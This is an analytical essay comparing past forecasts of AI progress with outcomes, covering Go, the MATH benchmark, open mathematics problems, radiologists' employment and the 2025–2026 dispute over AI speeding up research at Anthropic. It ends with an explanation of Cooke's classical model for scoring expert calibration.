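In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. By 2014 computers had long beaten the best people at chess, but no program had beaten a top Go professional on a full-sized board without a handicap of extra starting stones. That March Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" but said he did not like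 to make predictions.

Few other programmers gave a date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, go* that progress had slowed in recent years and that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. They knew the problem well, since their program, Fuego, had beaten a world-class player without a handicap on a small board in 2009.

Extrapolating the trend gave an earlier date. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found from several sources that programs had been gaining about one stone of strength a year. Progress was uneven. In one long-running challenge, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it didn't change for three years. Grace gave no date for beating a professional, but Hiroshi Yamashita, also a Go programmer, had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in 2015.

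Anyone could have repeated the exercise in 2014. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* supplies a scale on which a top professional ranks as 9 dan, each amateur dan equals one stone, and a four-stone handicap is worth about 3.5 stones. The win over Yoda then puts Crazy Stone at about 5.5 dan:

years to a top professional = (9 − 5.5) ÷ 1 stone a year = 3.5

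That gives a date of autumn 2017. The starting point is uncertain because it rests on one game, and Yoda beat Zen, another leading program, in the next match. If Crazy Stone was a stone weaker than that game suggested, the date moves to 2018. Coulom's forecast of ten years implies a gain of only about a third of a stone a year.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Yamashita's predicted date was about a year too early and Coulom's about eight years too late.

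Between those two matches, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress, analyzed whether the trend had pointed to AlphaGo. Brundage thought the few forecasts that extrapolated data had come fairly close, and that people should have known not to take gut feelings about Go very seriously. But the trend had slowed after 2011, so by early 2015 Yamashita would probably have given a later date. Progress then sped up just before AlphaGo appeared, as other programs began using neural networks.

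Brundage also doubted that AlphaGo had broken the trend. Earlier programs were mostly the work of one or two people or a university group, whereas DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and far more hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend for small teams, but nobody had drawn a trend that accounted for a large company entering the field.

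The programmers had misjudged hardware in particular, telling Levinovitz that success would have little to do with processing power. The experiments that Grace collected showed that a program would win about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Each further doubling helped less, but a company could afford many doublings. Coulom knew as much as anyone about writing Go programs, but the date depended on how much a company was willing to spend, and people inside DeepMind were better placed to know that.

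Someone can also get the date right for the wrong reason. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a world-champion Go machine was possible within ten years. AlphaGo arrived nine years later. But Hsu had expected such a machine to use the kind of exhaustive search Deep Blue used, and thought Monte Carlo methods, which judge a move by playing out many random games, would not play a significant role. AlphaGo combined those methods with neural networks.

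The common story that experts thought Go was a decade away is based on very few recorded forecasts, because nobody had surveyed the experts. Some experts were more optimistic. Michael Bowling, who had helped build a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. But Brundage published this only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so it can't count as a forecast recorded in advance.

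### The MATH benchmark

In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, introduced it as "one area where just scaling things up doesn't help". The best score that summer was 6.9%.

Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had made the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of AI's progress on it through Hypermind, a site where people win money for accurate predictions. The contest opened in August 2021 and covered four benchmarks. The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025.

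The last figure startled Steinhardt, who had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2025 might not have reached 50% even at the top of its range, according to a post that August. Steinhardt assumed the forecasters were right but wanted to know how they had got their numbers.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google published a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected that level in 2025.

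| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges, which would happen on about one question in ten if the forecasters were calibrated. The MATH result also depended on timing, since Google's model would have missed the deadline if it had come out a day later, on 1 July.

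The MATH forecast may have been too low because the forecasters thought in percentage points, a mistake Todd describes in writing about later forecasts. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The forecast amounted to a little under one doubling in a year, but the score doubled almost three times.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried. The prizes came to only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Eli Lifland, who had published his own MATH forecast, thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. For 2026, the group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about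 one in four.

A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the forecasters had very little data. The published scores came from two older language models, tested without having them write out their reasoning or taking the most common of several answers. Google's model used both techniques. With so few attempts, a low score was weak evidence of how hard the benchmark would be. The reader also mentioned LAMBADA, an earlier language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected cases like this would at least have given a much wider range.

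The forecasters beat the researcher who knew the benchmark best, but they were still 38 points off, compared with 43 for a forecast of no change. They can't be compared with other machine-learning researchers, who left no forecasts. Steinhardt believed the typical researcher would have done worse still, but the evidence was anecdotal, including one person who had called the dataset pointless because its problems were so far beyond AI. Steinhardt invited researchers to challenge this view by registering forecasts for the following year.

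### Open problems in mathematics

AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2025, years before the 2022 tournament's participants expected. Olympiad problems, like MATH problems, have known answers. Many people thought open problems, which don't, would be much harder for AI. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054.

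The LEAP panel was more optimistic. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy et al., 2025). The two answers aren't strictly comparable, because LEAP's question also counted substantial help and the panel answered later, after more progress.

OpenAI's agents produced their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. In November another proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list. The median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late. LEAP's 60% did better, but if the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years meant only about 6% a year, and two solutions arrived within three months.

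Forecasters who relied on trends also expected slower progress. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". Todd hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to approach the maximum so quickly, and thought there might be a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters couldn't measure that gap with a trend line, because AI hadn't yet solved any Millennium problem. They had to extrapolate a benchmark and then guess which score, if any, would be enough.

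Todd's 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 if the question is whether AI could solve such a problem by the end of 2027. It scores about 0.005 if the prize institute must have recognised the solution by then, because the institute's waiting rule makes the answer "no".

The closest forecasts came from people in or near the industry. Demis Hassabis's date was off by only a few months. He had an incentive to be optimistic, but he also knew what DeepMind was working on and how well it was going, just as its staff had known about its work on Go. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting AI's success in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but his remark was wrong in any ordinary sense.

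Mathematicians are missing from this comparison. They were best placed to say how hard the problems were, but they don't seem to have left any dated forecasts from before September 2026 that anyone could score. The surveys mostly asked AI researchers, economists and policy specialists, so we can't say whether mathematicians would have forecast more accurately than AI researchers.

### Radiologists' jobs

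In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Inside Story gives a longer version, in which he allowed that "it might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

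The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. The other speakers included two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what AI could do, while the advice also assumed that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. The prediction is hard to check because Hinton didn't say which scans AI would read better or by what measure, but the assumption about jobs is easier to check.

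Employment of radiologists has grown despite the prediction that AI would make them obsolete. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One hospital group can't represent the whole country, but CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and such high pay suggests that hospitals still need radiologists.

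AI did enter radiology. According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), Mayo Clinic radiologist Theodora Potretzke helped develop a tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But saving time on each scan reduces the need for radiologists only if growth in the number of scans doesn't offset it. If AI cuts the time per scan by 20% while the number of scans rises by 30%, the total work is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was, so the hospital needs 4% more radiologists. The specialists who spoke to CNN pointed to growing demand for imaging and an ageing population.

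Hinton has since admitted to focusing too narrowly on image analysis and overestimating the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, and now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

Radiologists left no dated forecast from around 2016 to compare with Hinton's, so it isn't clear that they won this argument. Their published replies came after his five years were up. One, in The New Republic in 2024, was by a doctor who was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was by then in the second year of specialist training. But people who trained as radiologists in those years, and hospitals that kept hiring, were in effect betting against Hinton. They were right, and a forecaster who had predicted that employment would carry on as before would have been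 right too.

The advice also looks worse because this doctor had already spent eight years in training. If students had followed it in 2016, the shortage would have appeared in the mid-2020s, when hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic were expanding. A forecaster who wants to act on a prediction about jobs has to get both the timing and the direction right.

### The four disputes compared

| Dispute | Slower forecast | Faster forecast | Outcome |
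|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Coulom, 2014: a win over a top professional in about 2024 | Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go in 2015 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
| MATH | Steinhardt, 2021: 50% by 2025 perhaps above the whole range | Hypermind forecasters, 2021: 52% by 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| Open problems | AI researchers, 2024: about 2054. LEAP experts, 2025: 60% by 2040 | Hassabis, 2025: perhaps mid-2026 | AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
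| Radiology | None on record | Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by 2021, perhaps 2026, so stop training them | Employment of radiologists has grown |

In the three disputes about what AI could do, the faster forecast was closer, and most of the forecasts were too slow. The only forecast about jobs was too fast. The type of question mattered more than who answered it. Yamashita and Coulom both wrote Go programs, but Yamashita extrapolated a trend and Coulom gave an impression. Hassabis and Hinton were both leading AI researchers, but Hassabis predicted what his own company might do and Hinton predicted what hospitals would do.

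Four cases can't show how often either kind of mistake happens, especially since people remember these disputes for their surprising outcomes. One of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, a test of altered images, improved more slowly than the forecasters expected, but it is much less famous than MATH. Accurate forecasts also get less attention. For example, the forecast from the survey that Epoch AI analysed was within a point of the best FrontierMath score for 2025.

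Over a longer period, it is easy to find predictions that put the arrival of AI too early. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, notes that people in the 1940s often expected machines with general human-level intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since receded by roughly one year every year. Someone who picked four cases from the 1960s could have concluded that forecasts of AI's capabilities are nearly always too early.

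## The 2025–2026 dispute over how much AI speeds up its own developers

The dispute over how much AI speeds up its own developers is much better documented than the disputes over Go and radiology, in which few people wrote down a forecast that anyone could check. From early 2025 to late 2026, programmers, Anthropic's staff and outside forecasters repeatedly gave numerical estimates of the speedup, while METR ran two experiments, a large survey and an investigation inside Anthropic.

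### The 2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

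Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Everyone METR asked had expected AI to save time.

| Who | Change in time they predicted or believed | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside economists | 39% less | 58 points |
| Outside AI experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| The developers, before the trial | 24% less | 43 points |
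| The developers, after the trial | 20% less | 39 points |
| The rule "AI makes no difference" | 0% | 19 points |

The developers' estimates were closer than the outside experts', but the naive rule was more accurate than either. The developers barely changed their estimates after doing the work, even though they had timed it themselves. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who fixed a bug in three hours with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it.

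The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on programmers in general, because the group was small, knew its projects unusually well and used early-2025 tools.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that those ten now took 18% less time when they could use AI (an uplift of about 1.2x), and that the new recruits took 4% less (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

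METR called these figures unreliable and said the true speedup was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment will show no saving.

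Other problems blurred the results:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part.
- Some developers worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.
- One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

The selection effects affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so METR thinks the bias is limited. Forecasters should still treat 1.04x to 1.2x as a likely lower bound. Kokotajlo gave these figures some weight in arriving at 2x, but averaging a lower bound with other people's best guesses gives too low an estimate. The bias also grows as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most are the first to refuse to work without it.

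### What 349 workers believed

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026 and published in May, avoided that problem because nobody had to give up AI. But it measured only what people believed. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed and a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

On one question about value, METR also asked respondents to look back a year and ahead a year. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The gain over 1x had therefore grown from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. Like the LEAP panel, respondents expected a slowdown. Their 2027 forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months, while continuing the earlier trend in their answers would give about 4.3x.

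The 1.3x estimate for March 2025 is also suspect, because METR's trial was finding at the time that AI slowed developers down. But the trial covered a different group, and value is not the same as time saved.

METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. Knowing about the trial may have made them more accurate, or they may have overreacted to it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Its researchers also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. The researchers could look at public work from two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated the value of what they produced.

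Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to the decisions about what AI is worth, how much more value employees produce.

### Anthropic's polls

Anthropic has mostly asked the employees themselves. The answers rose quickly, but Anthropic asked different groups in different ways.

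| Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | Median 1.25x |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| March 2026 | About 130 people, in a poll on the messaging app Slack | Geometric mean 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | Average about 12x |

The first figure equals the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they had achieved, since a 20% saving in time is an uplift of 1.25x. Their actual uplift was 0.84x.

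In *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter didn't believe the November 2025 figures and cited METR's trial as the reason. Someone in the thread also observed that, at face value, the figures would mean that even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress.

In May 2026 METR criticized another use Anthropic had made of its staff's answers. That February, Anthropic had argued in a report, partly based on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and because METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence,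 including its own tests of the model.

The criticized survey gave reassuring answers, but the same flaws in method would make an alarming survey equally uninformative. The flaws are therefore not a reason to adjust staff estimates up or down.

### Two ways to discount 4x

A forecaster could use the 2025 trial to correct the staff's 4x, but there are two ways of doing it and they disagree.

The developers in the trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84). Dividing 4x by 1.5 gives about 2.7x.

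They also misjudged the time they needed by 39 percentage points. At a 4x uplift, work takes 25% of the time it would otherwise take. Adding 39 points makes that 64%, which is an uplift of 1.56x.

The second answer happens to match the guess of about 1.55x that Greenblatt published in April, although Greenblatt gave no such calculation and stressed that the number was very uncertain. By August, Greenblatt had moved to 1.7x and Kokotajlo had settled on 2x for coding. All these figures are below the first method's 2.7x.

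The choice of method matters more as the reported numbers grow. The October poll's 12x becomes about 8x if the forecaster divides and about 2.1x if they add 39 points. Neither correction is reliable, because both assume that Anthropic's staff in 2026 misjudge their own speedup as badly as 16 volunteers did with much weaker tools.

In Redwood Research's April post, Greenblatt asked for better evidence, ideally from a third party that would survey or interview Anthropic's employees, managers and leaders. METR began something close to that four months later.

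### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

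Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased Anthropic models, which METR dated by when most employees could use them. Without those models, the speedup looked more like a single jump.

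That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The result depends heavily on how hard the analyst assumes the tasks are. If a model's score rises from 80% to 90%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the last questions are than the earlier ones. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, so this assumption matters more each year.

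When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### How much of it is due to AI

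METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

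Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

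Anthropic's public statements had also been less alarming than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using one of Anthropic's own indicators, METR calculated 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

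Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but the threshold gave the company a reason not to report 2x. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a laboratory's official figures are always inflated.

There are good reasons to give METR's judgment a lot of weight, even without the evidence behind it. METR had access that outsiders lack, and it depends on donations, not on the companies it assesses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The team changed its mind after seeing the data.

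The team also didn't ask to try the unreleased models. One member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in the future if it criticized redactions.

### Did the assessment confirm 4x?

The November figure of "twice as fast" does not prove that either the staff or the forecasters were right in April. METR measured the pace of progress, not labour productivity, and it did so in October, after Anthropic had developed stronger models.

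To compare the claims, we first need the part of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7x, roughly what a 2x acceleration and an 80% AI share imply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Reversing Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress then gives a labour uplift of about 3.7x for October. With the same 80% share, the uplift would be about 1.7x if Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times its old pace, and almost 8x if it was 3 times the old pace.

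Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gets a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under a conversion much like Greenblatt's, with labour and computing power counting about equally, a doubled pace implies a labour uplift of about 4x to 9x. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last, an effect Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it may have to be around 10x after several months.

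Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12x from Anthropic's October polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The last column gives estimates of what each conversion implies for March 2026, when staff reported 4x. These assume that the gain over 1x had been doubling every 3.5 to 5 months, the two doubling times Kokotajlo considered in August.

| Source | Uplift in October 2026 | Uplift in March 2026 |
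|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's conversion | 3.7x | 1.7x to 2x |
| Cotra's argument | about 10x | 3.3x to 4.4x |
| Anthropic's staff | about 12x | 4x |

Greenblatt's spring estimate looks only slightly low under Greenblatt's own conversion, while the staff were about right under Cotra's. The dispute over the 4x figure now depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which can't be determined from METR's public data.

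Cotra's point about easy ideas is the most open to question. If researchers hadn't used up many easy ideas by October, perhaps because most of the speedup was recent, the required uplift is closer to 4–9x. If the speedup began in late 2025 and had other causes, as METR suspects, the easy ideas were still used up, no matter who found them. Both possibilities fit the public evidence.

### OpenAI's figures

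Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published a different kind of figure. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's agents finished research tasks assigned by staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

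A simple calculation can turn an agent's success rate into an estimate of uplift. Suppose a researcher hands every three-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the failed tasks by hand. At March's 23% success rate, the average task takes about 2.8 hours, a speedup of 1.07x that the researcher would hardly notice. At October's 46%, it takes about 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4x that the researcher would certainly notice. Checking takes the same time whether the agent succeeds or fails, so agents save little time until they succeed fairly often, and then the savings grow quickly.

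These numbers assume that the researcher hands over every task and waits for the agent. People who run several agents at once would gain more. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, so the success rate could understate the improvement.

OpenAI's data also support the practitioners who doubt benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the data with the time horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. The gap widened between June and October.

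That fits METR's warning that its doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on problems with clear answers but more slowly on the messier parts of research, which OpenAI's staff also hand to agents. If so, estimates of labour uplift that start from benchmark progress are too high, especially Cotra's 10x. But OpenAI's rate doubled in seven months, which is hard to explain if AI makes almost no difference to research.

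### Where the forecasters went wrong

In 2025, METR's trial supported the sceptics, and people who refused to take self-reports at face value that year were right.

The sceptics were less successful in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year, but METR's central estimate implies about 1.7x from AI alone. Greenblatt's range would be right only if the true speedup from AI were about 1.2x, near the bottom of METR's plausible range. Even Kokotajlo, who was more bullish, had thought a speedup as large as 1.7x very unlikely by November.

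Their main mistake was probably about how the speedup grew, not how large it was in spring. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, which Greenblatt's April figure of 1.55x also implies. If so, the April guess was good, and most of the acceleration came later.

The staff's answers contained useful information about that growth. The speedup they reported rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, so the gain over 1x went from 3 to 11, doubling about every 3.7 months. That is close to the 3.5 months Kokotajlo had calculated from the two earlier polls before choosing five months instead. In this case the practitioners' trend did better than the forecasters' adjustment to it, even if the speedups they reported were too high. The match doesn't prove that the growth was real, since people who expect their uplift to keep growing may report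 that it has.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that anyone who made a major update in November had been making a mistake before then. People inside the laboratories had already been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's assessment.

That is fair to people who had given the insiders no weight, but less fair to those who had discounted them, because the insiders had a record of overstated numbers and outsiders could not tell which reports to believe. Anthropic itself says that its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Someone who had deferred to the staff's 4x figure in April would have expected, using Greenblatt's conversion, that progress was already running at about 1.75 times its normal pace, some months before METR found anything like that.

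Anthropic could have made the dispute easier to judge. In April, Greenblatt asked for the exact wording of the survey question and for a definition of uplift that staff understood before they answered. Employees were still answering by emoji vote in October, when the reported figure was three times as high.

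## Turning a record into a weight: Cooke's classical model

Once a forecaster and a practitioner have both made predictions that can be scored, an analyst still has to turn their records into w, the weight on the practitioner. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, where decisions can't wait for the outcomes. An "expert" in this method can be a person, a computer program or a combination, according to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022). A forecaster could therefore enter the output of a timeline simulation, and an analyst could enter METR's straight line as a competing expert.

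### From ten answers to a calibration score

The analyst asks every participant the same seed questions, usually about ten. These are questions from the participants' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the participants don't know. For each question, a participant gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For example, a participant might answer 30%, 50% and 70% when asked for the best score on some benchmark in six months.

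The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the participant is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. The analyst counts how many actually did. With p for the expected shares and s for the observed ones, the gap between them is the relative entropy:

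I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

This is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The analyst then multiplies by twice the number of seed questions, N, and looks up the result:

calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p)

The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. The higher it is, the more easily luck explains the gap.

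Suppose a practitioner and a forecaster each answer ten seed questions about AI. Five of the true values fall just below the practitioner's medians, four fall just above them, and one falls above the practitioner's high value. The forecaster expected slow progress, and half of the true values fall above the forecaster's high values.

| Interval | Expected share | Practitioner's share | s × ln(s ÷ p) | Forecaster's share | s × ln(s ÷ p) |
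|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low value to median | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Median to high value | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Above the high value | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 1.151 |
| Sum, I(s, p) | | | 0.075 | | 0.867 |

Multiplying by 20 gives about 1.5 for the practitioner and 17.3 for the forecaster. The calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.0006.

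The score falls quickly as the number of surprises grows. The next table is for ten questions, with no true values below the low value and the rest split as evenly as possible around the median.

| True values above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.0006 |

Someone who is never surprised scores slightly worse than someone who is surprised once, because a calibrated person would be surprised by the answer to about one question in ten.

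Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that nobody can score above 0.83 with ten questions. They also describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four medians, which one of them happened to get exactly right. Because of how the method treats a true value that equals the median, that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences, but defends using ten as a compromise that doesn't exhaust participants.

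The calibration score also does not reflect the size of a miss. The answer to the 2025 revenue question was $30.4 billion, so a participant with a high value of $30 billion and one with a high value of $16 billion would each have had one surprise.

A Brier score reflects the size of each error, but Cooke argues that it can fail to show that a forecaster's record as a whole is bad. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model instead compares all the predictions with all the outcomes at once.

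### Why narrow ranges can't rescue a bad record

A participant could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how narrow they are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range, the smallest interval that contains everyone's quantiles and the true value, plus 10% at each end. For a percentage the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. If r is the fraction of the background range that each interval takes up, then:

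information score = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p ÷ r)

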